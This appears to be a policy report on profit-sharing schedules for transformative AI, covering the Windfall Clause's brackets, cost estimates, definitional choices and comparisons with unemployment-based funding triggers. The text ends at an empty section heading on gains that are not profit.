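# Design criteria for profit-sharing schedules in transformative AI

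## What is a profit-sharing schedule for AI, and what should it achieve?

A profit-sharing schedule is a rule that sets how much a firm owes based on a measure of its success, much as an income tax table sets a household's tax based on its income. For AI, the firm is a company that builds or uses very capable AI systems, and it pays the public or a fund acting for the public. The measure of success is usually the company's annual profit but can also be its stock market value. A legislature can impose a schedule, or a company can bind itself to one by contract. Writers on the subject call a firm bound by a schedule a signatory.

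Interest in such schedules comes from the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The wealth from factories, steam power and railways went at first to a few countries and a few people. Advocates of a schedule want to settle beforehand how much of the gain from AI its makers will share, and when they will start.

The profit to be shared is called windfall, meaning profit so large that a firm could not earn it without a transformative breakthrough in AI. A firm's accounts don't show whether AI caused its profit, so a working schedule needs a numerical threshold as a proxy. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests annual pre-tax profit of at least 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. At today's output that is somewhat more than $1 trillion.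 The paper found no firm in history that had earned that much. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made about 0.06% of GWP that year, and Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm the paper put above 0.1%. A size threshold catches large profits from any source, including oil. This hardly matters at 1% of GWP, but it matters more for a schedule that begins much lower, where ordinary successful companies would also qualify.

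Two rates describe any schedule. The marginal rate is the share owed on the next dollar of profit, and it determines whether the firm gains by earning that dollar. The average rate is the total owed divided by total profit, and it determines how much the public receives from a given profit. Suppose a firm owes nothing on its first $100 billion of profit and 10% of everything above that. If it earns $150 billion, it owes $5 billion, so its marginal rate is 10% and its average rate is about 3.3%. If it earns $300 billion, it owes $20 billion, and its average rate rises to about 6.7% while its marginal rate stays at 10%.

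### From Bostrom's ceiling to the Windfall Clause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an early schedule of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A firm working on AI might promise that its shareholders would take all profit up to a very high ceiling, say $1 trillion a year, and that everything above it would go to humanity, in equal shares or by some other universal moral standard. The marginal rate is zero up to $1 trillion and 100% above it. A firm that earned $1.5 trillion in a year would give away $500 billion, an average rate of 33%.

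Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm almost nothing, since any given firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling and managers and investors ordinarily ignore chances that small. If firms widely adopted the promise and kept it, everyone else would be guaranteed a share if one company's profits exceeded the ceiling. Bostrom extended the idea to countries: states could agree that if one of them ever produced more than, say, 90% of world output, it would distribute the excess evenly to all. Both examples illustrated a broader moral norm, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should serve all of humanity, and Bostrom expected others to refine the norm later into verifiable requirements.

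Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, liked the idea but did not pursue it for some years. Company directors owe duties to shareholders, and it was unclear whether they could lawfully promise away a large part of the profits. Cullen O'Keefe, who came to the institute as an intern in the summer of 2018, looked into the law and concluded that they could, as he recounts in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

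O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues set out the proposal in *The Windfall Clause*, a short conference paper from December 2019, and in a full report with the same title in January 2020. A Windfall Clause is a contract under which an AI firm commits in advance to donate part of any windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues kept Bostrom's name for it but replaced the single ceiling with a marginal rate that rises in steps as profit grows relative to the world economy. They offered the particular steps as a proof of concept and said that an ideal version might look very different.

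### Why share a windfall at all

The proposal rests on four public motives, one of which is the loss of work. If AI systems come to do almost any task better than a person can, many people may be unable to earn a living through no fault of their own, and windfall money could support or retrain them. O'Keefe and colleagues do not predict this outcome, and they note that experts disagree about it. A nontrivial chance of lasting unemployment is enough to support their proposal, because a firm that never earns a windfall never owes a large sum.

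Another motive is to limit the concentration of wealth, which could be a problem even if most people keep their jobs. Relatively few people own shares in AI companies, and a few firms may come to dominate the industry. Concentration matters because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and because great fortunes tend to bring political power. A private contract can also send money anywhere, including to countries with no AI industry to tax, whereas taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that levies them.

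The payments could also help people through the transition. O'Keefe and colleagues describe them as a sort of "unemployability insurance" for people whose work disappears faster than they can retrain. They argue that people whose standard of living holds up are less likely to support drastic or destabilising responses to the new economy.

The last motive concerns norms. Many AI companies have announced ethical principles, and critics have dismissed some of these as public relations. A contract that commits money is harder to dismiss. In the podcast interview, O'Keefe said that such a contract would make a company's devotion to the common good a testable hypothesis.

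These motives call for different schedules. A modest payment that a firm cannot escape would do much to establish a norm, whereas supporting a large population without work would take enormous sums. A test based on one firm's profit fits the worry about concentration closely but the worry about jobs only loosely. AI could displace a great many workers while competition kept every AI company's profit far below 1% of GWP, and then nobody would owe anything substantial. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that turbulence can come without a windfall, and that the Clause helps only when a windfall triggers it.

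Since the Clause is voluntary, firms need their own reasons to sign. The 2020 report lists goodwill among customers and the public, an advantage in hiring researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and a lower risk that governments will tax or expropriate the firm. It cites research linking corporate responsibility to financial performance and lower wage costs, but that research concerns ordinary corporate giving, which is much smaller than a windfall donation. O'Keefe said in the interview that whether signing is in a company's economic interest is a separate question.

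### Why commit early

Firms commit to the Clause *ex ante*, before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall. The main argument for this timing is Bostrom's argument about cost, which O'Keefe and colleagues quantified in the conference paper. They imagined a firm that earns $5 trillion a year from 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), and that owes about $488 billion every year from then on. Discounting at roughly 10% a year, they put the present cost of that obligation at about $65 billion. If the firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of ever reaching that position, the expected cost of signing was about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million in 2010 dollars.

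Applying the stated assumptions strictly gives a higher expected cost. Payments that begin in 2060, discounted at exactly 10%, have a 2019 value of about $108 billion, which makes the expected cost about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either amount. The assumed 1% chance of a windfall matters much more than the discounting, because the expected cost rises in proportion to the probability. At a 20% chance, even the lower estimate becomes $13 billion. Firms therefore have reason to sign early, since one that already expects a windfall would be giving up a substantial sum, and its shareholders would know it.

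The law also supports the case, because American courts generally judge a business decision by what directors could reasonably expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. Zuckerberg eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would look absurd as pay chosen in hindsight, but the grant was probably reasonable at the time. A donation promised while a windfall is improbable could be defended in a similar way.

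Timing also affects the quality of the bargain. People can discuss terms more sensibly while economic conditions are "calm" (the 2020 report's word) than after some parties have become much richer and others resentful.

Nobody writing a schedule decades ahead knows how large the gains from AI will be or how much help people will need. O'Keefe acknowledged this in the interview and explained that the commitment was designed to deal with it, because signatories owe little unless the windfall arrives, and the share they owe rises with its size.

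### Six criteria for a schedule

O'Keefe and colleagues list six desirable properties, or desiderata, for the rule that sets how much a firm owes. They present these as practical considerations to start a discussion and do not derive them from a formal theory of what a firm ought to pay. The rest of this report uses the names in the first column below.

| Criterion | What it means | Purpose | Name in 2019 and 2020 |
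|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | It is easy to determine whether a signatory has met its obligations | Avoids costly disputes, makes the promise easier to enforce, brings the firm public credit | The same in both |
| Scale-sensitivity | The amount owed depends on the size of the world economy | Keeps attention on how large a profit is relative to everything else | "Elasticity", then "Scale-sensitivity" |
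| Adequacy | The amount owed is in proportion to the problems it is meant to address | Takes the reasons for sharing seriously | The same in both |
| Near-windfall commitment | A small payment falls due before profits reach windfall size | Shows that signatories mean to pay, and tests the arrangement | "Nominal Near-Windfall Commitment", then "Pre-Windfall Commitment" |
| Incentive compatibility | A signatory always gains by earning more, and does not gain by hiding it | Reduces the temptation to evade, and the risk of dampening innovation | "Incentive Alignment" in both |
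| Competitiveness | A signatory is not at a disadvantage against firms that have not signed | Prevents firms that refuse to share from overtaking those that agree | The same in both |

The full report kept the conference paper's list of criteria but changed their names and some of their content. Enforceability became one of the purposes of transparency, and addressing the worry about innovation became one of the purposes of incentive compatibility. In the fuller 2020 discussion, adequacy is also a more modest demand than the table suggests. The payment should be large enough to reduce the problems significantly, and other actors will have to do the rest. Competitiveness there also means that a signatory should not have to cut its investment to an unacceptable level once the large payments begin.

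Bostrom's ceiling does well on transparency because it has one threshold and one rate. It may also do well on adequacy, because every dollar of profit past the ceiling goes to the public. But a ceiling fixed in dollars ignores growth. In the 2060 economy that O'Keefe and colleagues assume, $1 trillion is less than 0.4% of GWP, well below their threshold for a windfall. A firm with $999 billion in profit owes nothing and has had no practice in paying. Past the ceiling, the firm keeps none of its additional profit, so it has no financial reason to earn more and some reason to spend the money on itself before it counts as profit. An investor choosing between this firm and an unbound rival would notice that only the rival's gains are unlimited.

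In 2026, legislators and companies began proposing specific shares. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate on 18 June, would oblige some AI companies to hand over half of their equity, in a single transfer, to a fund that the government manages, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% stake from each leading company. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its own shares, subject to stockholder approval, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Anthropic then went public at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, which makes a 5% stake worth about $75 billion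 (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). All three plans use company stock, and none bases the amount on annual profit.

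## How does a schedule turn profit into an amount owed?

The 2020 schedule works like an income tax with four brackets, but the brackets are shares of gross world product (GWP) instead of sums of money. An accountant applies it by dividing a firm's annual profit by GWP for the same year. O'Keefe and colleagues count pre-tax profit across the whole corporate group. In the table, P is profit and W is GWP. The first two columns are the 2020 schedule, and the other two follow from it by arithmetic.

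| Profit as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Amount owed | Average rate at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.01 × (P − 0.001W) | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.00009W + 0.20 × (P − 0.01W) | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 0.01809W + 0.50 × (P − 0.1W) | 46.8% |

Each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. A firm whose profit passes 1% of GWP by one dollar owes 20 cents on that dollar and nothing extra on the rest. The whole table fits into one formula for the amount owed, D:

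D = 0.01 × max(0, P − 0.001W) + 0.19 × max(0, P − 0.01W) + 0.30 × max(0, P − 0.1W)

Here max(0, x) means x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The second term uses 0.19 because the first term already takes 1% of every dollar, which brings the total on each dollar above 1% of GWP to 20%. The third term brings the total to 50% in the same way. If profit and GWP both doubled, the amount owed would double and the average rate would stay the same.

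The rate rises steeply from one bracket to the next. The International Monetary Fund forecast in October that world output would pass $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a page on a data-graphics site. In an economy of that size, a firm with profit of exactly 1% of GWP, or $1.28 trillion, would owe about $11.5 billion. A firm with twice that profit would owe about $267.5 billion, about 23 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm reaching the top bracket, because even with an unusually high profit margin of 20%, its revenue would have to equal half of GWP.

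### The worked example

The brackets produce the $488 billion obligation of the firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues chose the year from a survey of AI researchers about when machines might outperform people at every economically relevant task. They picked the profit for ease of illustration and make no claim that it is likely. The firm's profit is about 1.9% of GWP, so it reaches the third bracket:

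- It owes nothing on the first $268 billion.
- It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion.
- It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion. The average rate is 9.8% and the marginal rate is 20%. About 95% of the money comes from the 20% bracket, so the size of the payment depends almost entirely on how far profit exceeds 1% of GWP.

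The GWP figure comes from an OECD forecast that may not account for advanced AI, a weakness that O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge and set aside. A different forecast could change the amount owed considerably. If AI had raised GWP to $500 trillion by 2060, the same $5 trillion profit would be 1% of GWP and the firm would owe $45 billion.

### What the promise costs today

The estimated cost of signing in 2019 is based on a 1% chance that this firm reaches its windfall and a discount rate of 10%, which O'Keefe and colleagues take as the approximate cost of capital for internet software firms. Discounting reduces the cost of a payment due decades from now, because money set aside today can earn a return in the meantime.

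The sum printed in the 2020 report contains a discounting error. It multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting, but discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.10, or multiplying by about 0.909. The difference is trivial over one year, but over 41 years it reduces the present value of a dollar from 2.0 cents to 1.3 cents. Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to a discount rate of 11.1%, and it produces the published present cost of $64.9 billion and expected cost of $649 million.

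At exactly 10%, the present cost is about $108 billion if the first payment comes in 2060 and about $98 billion if it comes in 2061. The later date is more realistic, since nobody can calculate a year's profit or GWP until the year is over. With the 1% chance applied, the expected cost is between $0.98 billion and $1.08 billion. These corrected figures are about two and a half times the largest corporate cash donation of 2015, while O'Keefe and colleagues describe their figure as only 60% greater than that donation.

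The choice of rate matters far more than the slip. In the table, everything else in the example stays fixed, and the first payment is in 2061.

| Discount rate | Present cost if the windfall is certain | Expected cost at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,321 billion | $13.2 billion |
| 7% | $435 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 8% | $260 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 10% | $98 billion | $0.98 billion |
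| 12% | $39 billion | $0.39 billion |
| 15% | $11 billion | $0.11 billion |

The 10% discount rate may be too high, because analysts usually include expected inflation in a firm's cost of capital, while the $488 billion is in constant 2010 dollars. If the 10% includes 2% inflation, the matching rate for constant dollars is about 7.8%, and the expected cost is roughly $2.8 billion. That is more than four times the published figure, though a large technology company could still afford it.

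The example also assumes that the firm either earns $5 trillion or owes nothing. In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues say that a proper estimate would add up every possible outcome, weighted by its probability, which would include payments in the lower brackets. In the same 2060 economy, a firm with profit of exactly 1% of GWP would owe $24.12 billion a year. If the firm also had a 10% chance of earning that much, its expected payments would rise by $2.4 billion a year. The windfall itself accounts for $4.9 billion, so the expected cost of signing would rise by half.

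The same promise has a higher expected cost for a leading AI company than for one with little prospect of success. One variation in the 2020 report would correct for this by letting a firm with a better chance of a windfall commit to smaller payments. To face the same expected cost as a firm with a 1% chance, a firm with a 10% chance would promise a tenth as much, or about $49 billion a year instead of $488 billion. The awkward result is that the firms most likely to have a windfall would promise to share the smallest part of it.

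### Firms already in the 1% bracket

The 1% bracket is the schedule's near-windfall commitment. The 2020 report is inconsistent about whether any firm was in that bracket at the time. It places Saudi Aramco above the 0.1% line in one passage but concludes in another that no existing firm would owe anything.

At least two technology companies are now above the line. World output in 2025 was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so the line for that year was $118.2 billion. The chip designer NVIDIA (2026) reported pre-tax income of $141.5 billion for the year to 25 January 2026. That is 0.12% of GWP, twice Apple's share in 2018. NVIDIA would owe 1% of the $23.3 billion above the line, or about $233 million, which is 0.16% of its profit.

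Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $132.2 billion after tax in 2025, as the business news site Verdict reported. Its pre-tax profit was higher, so it would owe at least $140 million.

NVIDIA has since moved further into the bracket. It earned $58.3 billion and $59.7 billion after tax in the first two quarters of its current financial year, and reported another $65.3 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Adding the quarter before those brings its after-tax profit over four quarters to about $226 billion, or roughly 0.18% of 2026 GWP. Even on that figure, which excludes profit paid in tax, it would owe about $980 million. It would need five to six times as much profit to reach the 20% bracket.

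These are small sums for such companies, as O'Keefe and colleagues intended. They chose 1% because a typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue, already gives away about that share of its profit. The near-windfall commitment takes a smaller share, because its 1% applies only to profit above the bottom of the bracket. The average rate on the company's whole profit is at most 0.9%, at the top of the bracket. A company that already gives 1% of its profit to charity could meet the commitment by redirecting part of that money.

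Small payments before the windfall have uses besides raising money. A firm that has made them for years gets used to paying, and outsiders can see whether the arrangement works. If the firm later claimed that it had never meant to be bound, its record of paying would be legal evidence against it. The organisations that will distribute the money would also have a reason to set up their procedures early. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to negotiate those procedures more on their merits while little money is at stake. They concede that any payment before the windfall may make it harder to persuade firms to sign.

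O'Keefe and colleagues argue that firms will have time for all of this because profits are unlikely to jump quickly from the first bracket to the third. Profit must grow tenfold relative to GWP to cross the 1% bracket. That would take nearly 13 years for a firm whose profit grows 20% a year faster than the world economy, and a little over three years for a firm whose profit doubles relative to GWP every year. NVIDIA's after-tax profit over its latest four quarters was more than twice that of the four quarters before. Few firms keep up such a pace for long, but a firm that did would have made only three or four small payments before the 20% rate began.

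### What the table leaves open

The brackets set the rates, but a contract would also have to define exactly what the rates apply to. That definition matters as much as the rates, especially for a firm near a threshold. NVIDIA's accounts for the year to January 2026 contain four different amounts the rates could apply to.

| What the brackets apply to | NVIDIA's figure | The 0.1% line | Amount owed |
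|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax profit, the 2020 definition | $141.5 billion | $118.2 billion | $233 million |
| After-tax profit | $120.1 billion | $118.2 billion | $19 million |
| Revenue | $215.9 billion | $118.2 billion | $978 million |
| Pre-tax profit, with GWP adjusted for price differences between countries | $141.5 billion | $210.3 billion | Nothing |

Whether the brackets apply to profit before or after tax still makes a large difference at windfall size. If the firm in the 2060 example paid tax at 21%, the current US federal rate, it would have $3.95 trillion left. Applying the brackets to that amount would cut its payment from $488 billion to $278 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that the 20% rate is close to a typical corporate tax rate, so the Clause is in effect a second layer of tax. If the brackets applied to pre-tax profit and the payment were not deductible, the firm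 would keep 59 cents of its next dollar of profit. US law lets companies deduct charitable gifts, but only up to 10% of taxable income, as the 2020 report notes. Under the 2020 brackets, a firm's payment passes 10% of its profit once that profit exceeds about 1.9% of GWP, and above that level the firm would pay tax on some of the money it gave away.

O'Keefe and colleagues say that a finished schedule might have to adjust for tax, but they leave the adjustment out because tax is so complex. The conference paper mentions one simple adjustment, in which the Clause would excuse a firm from paying once its tax and donation together passed some reasonable limit.

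The conference paper says at one point that firms would pledge a rising percentage of "marginal revenue" as their profits grew. This is almost certainly a slip, because the table in the same paper applies the rates to marginal profits. The difference is large for a business with thin margins. A retailer with $700 billion in sales and $25 billion in profit would owe nothing if the brackets applied to profit. If they applied to revenue, it would owe $5.8 billion, or 23% of its profit, without having had a windfall. The paper's literal wording is worse still, because profit would set the bracket but the rate would apply to revenue. A firm in the 20% bracket that made 15 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales would owe 20 cents on that dollar.

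The 2020 schedule applies to each year's profit separately, which is simple but can make firms with uneven profits owe much more. Suppose GWP stays at $128 trillion for two years. A firm that earns $2.56 trillion in the first year and nothing in the second owes $267.5 billion. A firm that earns $1.28 trillion in each year owes $23 billion in all. The first owes nearly 12 times as much on the same total profit. Past losses also don't reduce the amount owed. An AI developer that lost $50 billion a year for four years and then earned $328 billion in the fifth would owe $2 billion, although its profit over the five years was only $128 billion.

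Adding up profit over a firm's whole life would remove these differences, but the thresholds would lose their meaning. A company that earned a steady $100 billion a year would pass $1.28 trillion in its thirteenth year, even without a breakthrough in AI. Averaging profit over a few years would be a reasonable compromise. With a two-year average, both firms in the example would owe $23 billion. The drawback is that a firm with a sudden windfall would take longer to reach the full rate.

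O'Keefe and colleagues would leave the estimate of gross world product (GWP) to a designated body such as the World Bank, but such bodies publish more than one measure. The IMF's figure for 2025 is $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $210.3 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the same goods costing less in poorer countries. Using purchasing power parity would raise every threshold by 78%. Market rates are the more natural choice for a company's profits, which are earned in actual dollars, and the 2020 report's own comparisons appear to use them. A contract would still have to specify the measure, because a firm just above a threshold at market rates would have reason to argue for purchasing power parity.

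## How much money must a schedule raise?

A schedule is adequate if firms would pay enough under it to cover the cost of dealing with the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues don't estimate that cost in their conference paper, and nobody can judge whether the brackets would raise enough until someone chooses an aim, decides whom it covers and estimates its cost.

### What the 2020 brackets would raise

If the world has ten billion people in 2060, an equal split of the $488 billion the firm owes that year would give each person about $49 a year, or 13 cents a day, in 2010 dollars. That is less than 0.2% of average output per person, which would be $26,800 in that economy. The money would matter much more to a smaller group. Split among 800 million people, roughly the number now living in extreme poverty, it would come to about $610 each.

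One firm must earn about 6% of GWP before the brackets raise 1% of GWP. The 1% bracket yields at most 0.009% of GWP, so the rest must come from the 20% bracket, which requires nearly 5% of GWP in profit above that bracket's threshold. At 2026 output, the firm would need a profit of $7.6 trillion, about 34 times NVIDIA's after-tax profit over its latest four quarters. The $1.28 trillion raised would be about $154 for everyone alive today.

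The schedule would raise $1.29 trillion only if a single firm earned all of that profit. Six firms that each earned 1% of GWP would have the same total profit but would together owe $69 billion, because none of them would reach the 20% rate. A schedule could avoid this by applying the brackets to the combined profit of all signatories and dividing the bill in proportion to their profits, but each firm's payment would then depend partly on how well its rivals did.

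Raising the rate would help more than lowering the threshold. If the 20% rate began at 0.1% of GWP, a firm would still need profit of 5.1% of GWP to owe 1% of GWP. If the rate above 1% of GWP were 50%, profit of 3% of GWP would be enough.

### What the aims would cost

The table compares the costs of some possible aims with 2026 GWP of $128 trillion. The last column shows the profit at which one firm's payment under the 2020 brackets would cover the whole cost.

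| Aim | Cost | Share of GWP | Profit one firm would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance for 5 million US workers | $50 billion a year | 0.04% | $1.5 trillion |
| Retraining 10 million US workers | $100 billion, once | 0.08% | $1.7 trillion |
| Cutting extreme poverty worldwide to 1% | $384 billion a year | 0.3% | $3.1 trillion |
| One $5,000 payment to every US adult | $1.35 trillion, once | 1.05% | $8.0 trillion |
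| $1 a day for everyone in the world | $3.0 trillion a year | 2.4% | $14.2 trillion |
| $12,000 a year for every US adult | $3.2 trillion a year | 2.5% | $14.6 trillion |
| $12,000 a year for everyone in the world | $100 trillion a year | 78% | No profit is large enough |

The cost estimates for retraining and wage insurance are rough illustrations. They assume that AI displaces ten million US workers, about 6% of the labour force, and that retraining costs $10,000 per worker. They also assume that half of these workers then take jobs that pay $20,000 a year less, and that the insurance covers half the loss.

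Wage insurance and retraining would cost much less than a basic income, but they may not work. The *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) reviews the evidence on both. US studies suggest that wage insurance can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, draw less in unemployment benefits and pay more income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Results for traditional government retraining are mixed, but short programmes linked to particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly. Both measures also require jobs for people to move into. If AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, Anthropic expects that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment. A schedule that raises enough for these measures could therefore raise far too little in that case, which is the one that worries its advocates most.

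*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the poverty estimate. It uses household surveys from 23 countries with half of the world's poor. Governments rarely know what each household consumes, so the researchers trained statistical models to predict it from observable traits such as housing materials. They then calculated the cheapest set of cash transfers that would bring the poverty rate down to 1%. The transfers would cost $170 billion a year in those countries. Extended to the whole world, they would cost about 0.3% of world output. Stanford Graduate School of Business puts the worldwide cost at $318 billion a year, and the table applies the 0.3% to 2026 output.

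The transfers cost only 19% as much as a basic income for everyone in the same 23 countries. They cost 5.5 times the amount by which they reduce the total shortfall below the poverty line, which is more than a programme with perfect information would cost. Sahoo and colleagues caution in an earlier draft that many of the surveys are several years old, that the estimates exclude the cost of delivering the money, and that such large transfers could push up local prices. The poverty line is also low, at $2.15 a day in 2017 prices adjusted for purchasing power, and using the newer $3.00 line raises the cost by half.

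For the United States, the table relies on an estimate by Kent Smetters, an economist who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, of the cost of President Trump's promised $5,000 "dividend" for every adult (Lichtenberg 2026, *Trump's $5,000 'dividend' is really a $1.15 trillion hole in the deficit*). The $1.35 trillion total implies about 270 million recipients, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion annually. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, or half the federal budget, according to a commentary in Semafor.

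Limiting who gets the money saves a lot only if the limit is tight. When Smetters excluded households with incomes above $400,000, the cost of the one-off payment fell by just 15%. A government could also pay everyone and recover the money from better-off people through income tax, which greatly reduces the net cost. But without that tax, a schedule that funds the whole programme from AI profits must raise the full $3.2 trillion.

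### Could AI income fund a basic income?

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI would have to become to fund a transfer worth 11% of US GDP, or about $12,000 a year per adult. It uses a growth model in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that 60% of AI income goes on operating and compliance costs, and that the public captures 14.5% of what is left, about the effective rate of federal corporate tax. Nayebi calls the AI income "AI rents", but the term covers all capital income from AI, whereas economic rent includes only the return above what was needed to attract the investment.

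The table gives Nayebi's results as multiples of the productivity of automation before AI. The last column shows the AI income each case requires, which is the transfer divided by the share the public receives after costs.

| Transfer | Public capture | AI productivity needed | AI income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% of GDP |
| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% of GDP |
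| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 times | 86% of GDP |
| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 times | 38% of GDP |

The top row describes an impossible economy because, at current capture, the government receives 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income. Even if AI income made up the entire economy, the government would collect only 5.8% of GDP. Higher productivity cannot make up the shortfall unless the country also taxes AI income earned abroad.

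The model also has a problem in how it represents capability. Nayebi assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Under that assumption, a higher capability value in the production formula raises capital's share of income but lowers the output of a given stock of machines and workers. Better AI should raise output, so the productivity multiples are not a reliable guide.

If AI income is counted after operating costs, as profit normally is, a basic income costing 11% of GDP requires AI income of 76% of GDP when the public captures 14.5% of it, or 33% of GDP when the public captures a third. All capital today earns only about a third of output. An AI-funded basic income on this scale is therefore possible in principle, but even with the public taking a third, AI would have to earn about as much as all capital does now.

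Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, examined which taxes could still raise money in such an economy. In the model of Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when the tax rises. With ε at 0.5, an illustrative value, the maximum is 50% of output when capital earns a third of income. It drops to 9.5% when capital earns 90%. US taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of GDP, so wage taxes alone could no longer support a government of today's size.

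Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as long as people remain the main consumers. Economic rent could be taxed at very high rates without discouraging the investment behind it. A profit-sharing schedule would ideally fall on rent alone, but a large profit can also be the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed. A schedule based on the size of the profit would tax both in the same way.

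They also consider a more extreme economy, in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. Society has to decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. The tax applies to both the capital and the year's return, so if the capital grows by 20% a year before tax, a 4% tax takes about a quarter of that growth. Under a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the best rate is about 11%, which takes more than 60% of the growth. These shares are close to the 20% and 50% rates in the 2020 brackets, but they would apply to the whole gain, not just the part above a threshold.

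### Schedules tied to unemployment

A schedule can also be keyed to need, so that payments depend on how much harm AI is doing and not on how much a firm earns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggested paying for it through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay sets out three tiers of US policy:

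- At about 5% unemployment, the government would give people investment accounts and subsidise retraining and wage insurance.
- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and make monthly payments to people who had used them up.
- Above historical peaks, it would replace income for a large part of the workforce, possibly through a basic income.

The tiers determine what the government spends but not what any firm owes. For the highest tier, Anthropic lists possible sources of money, including consumption taxes and levies on AI use, but proposes no rates. Turning the tiers into a schedule would require a rule for dividing the cost.

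That bill could be larger than AI companies can pay. US unemployment was 4.3% in June, according to an Associated Press report carried by WBOC, and each further percentage point is about 1.7 million people. If support cost $25,000 a year for each additional unemployed person, the bill would rise by about $240 billion a year at 10% unemployment, which is more than NVIDIA's after-tax profit over its latest four quarters. At 25%, close to the worst of the Great Depression, it would rise by about $880 billion.

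Anthropic chose unemployment because governments measure it regularly and people understand it. Using unemployment also removes the need for a forecast, which is useful when forecasts keep changing. In May 2025 Amodei warned of 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years. By May 2026 he was emphasising how AI could multiply what each worker produces, and the following month he returned to a starker view (Fortune, 2026).

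Unemployment figures can miss serious harm. People may keep their jobs while their pay and security decline, so Anthropic would also track wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income. People who give up looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. Official triggers can also be slow. The US programme that extends unemployment benefits in bad times has often started late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

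The thresholds may be too high. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models how AI might affect American jobs and growth. In its extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15.4% a year by 2030, and unemployment among people who began in cognitive occupations reaches 17.9%. Overall unemployment is only 11.9%, below the April 2020 peak of nearly 15%, so the highest tier would never begin. Anthropic gives the scenario no probability, and the model leaves out recessions and financial crises, which could push unemployment higher.

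By contrast, a profit trigger collects money only from firms that have it, and it collects more as income moves from workers to capital. Korinek and Lockwood value windfall clauses and public shareholdings for this reason, as insurance that pays little if AI stalls and a great deal if it transforms the economy. But profit doesn't measure how many people need help. The two triggers compare as follows.

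| Situation | Profit trigger | Unemployment trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One firm earns a windfall and most people keep their jobs | Firm pays | Nobody pays |
| Many people lose jobs, but competition keeps profits low | Nobody pays much | Payments fall due, but firms have little profit to pay from |
| People keep their jobs, but wages fall and profits stay low | Nobody pays much | Nobody pays |
| A pandemic or financial crisis causes mass unemployment | Nobody pays | AI firms pay for harm they did not cause |

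A schedule that combined profit and labour-market triggers would work better than one that used either alone. Profit would determine how much firms pay into a reserve, and unemployment, wages and labour's share of income would determine when the reserve pays out. Firms would never owe more than a set share of their profit, and money saved in prosperous years would be available in bad ones. The reserve would still be empty if AI displaced workers without producing large profits anywhere.

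### When the gains are not profit

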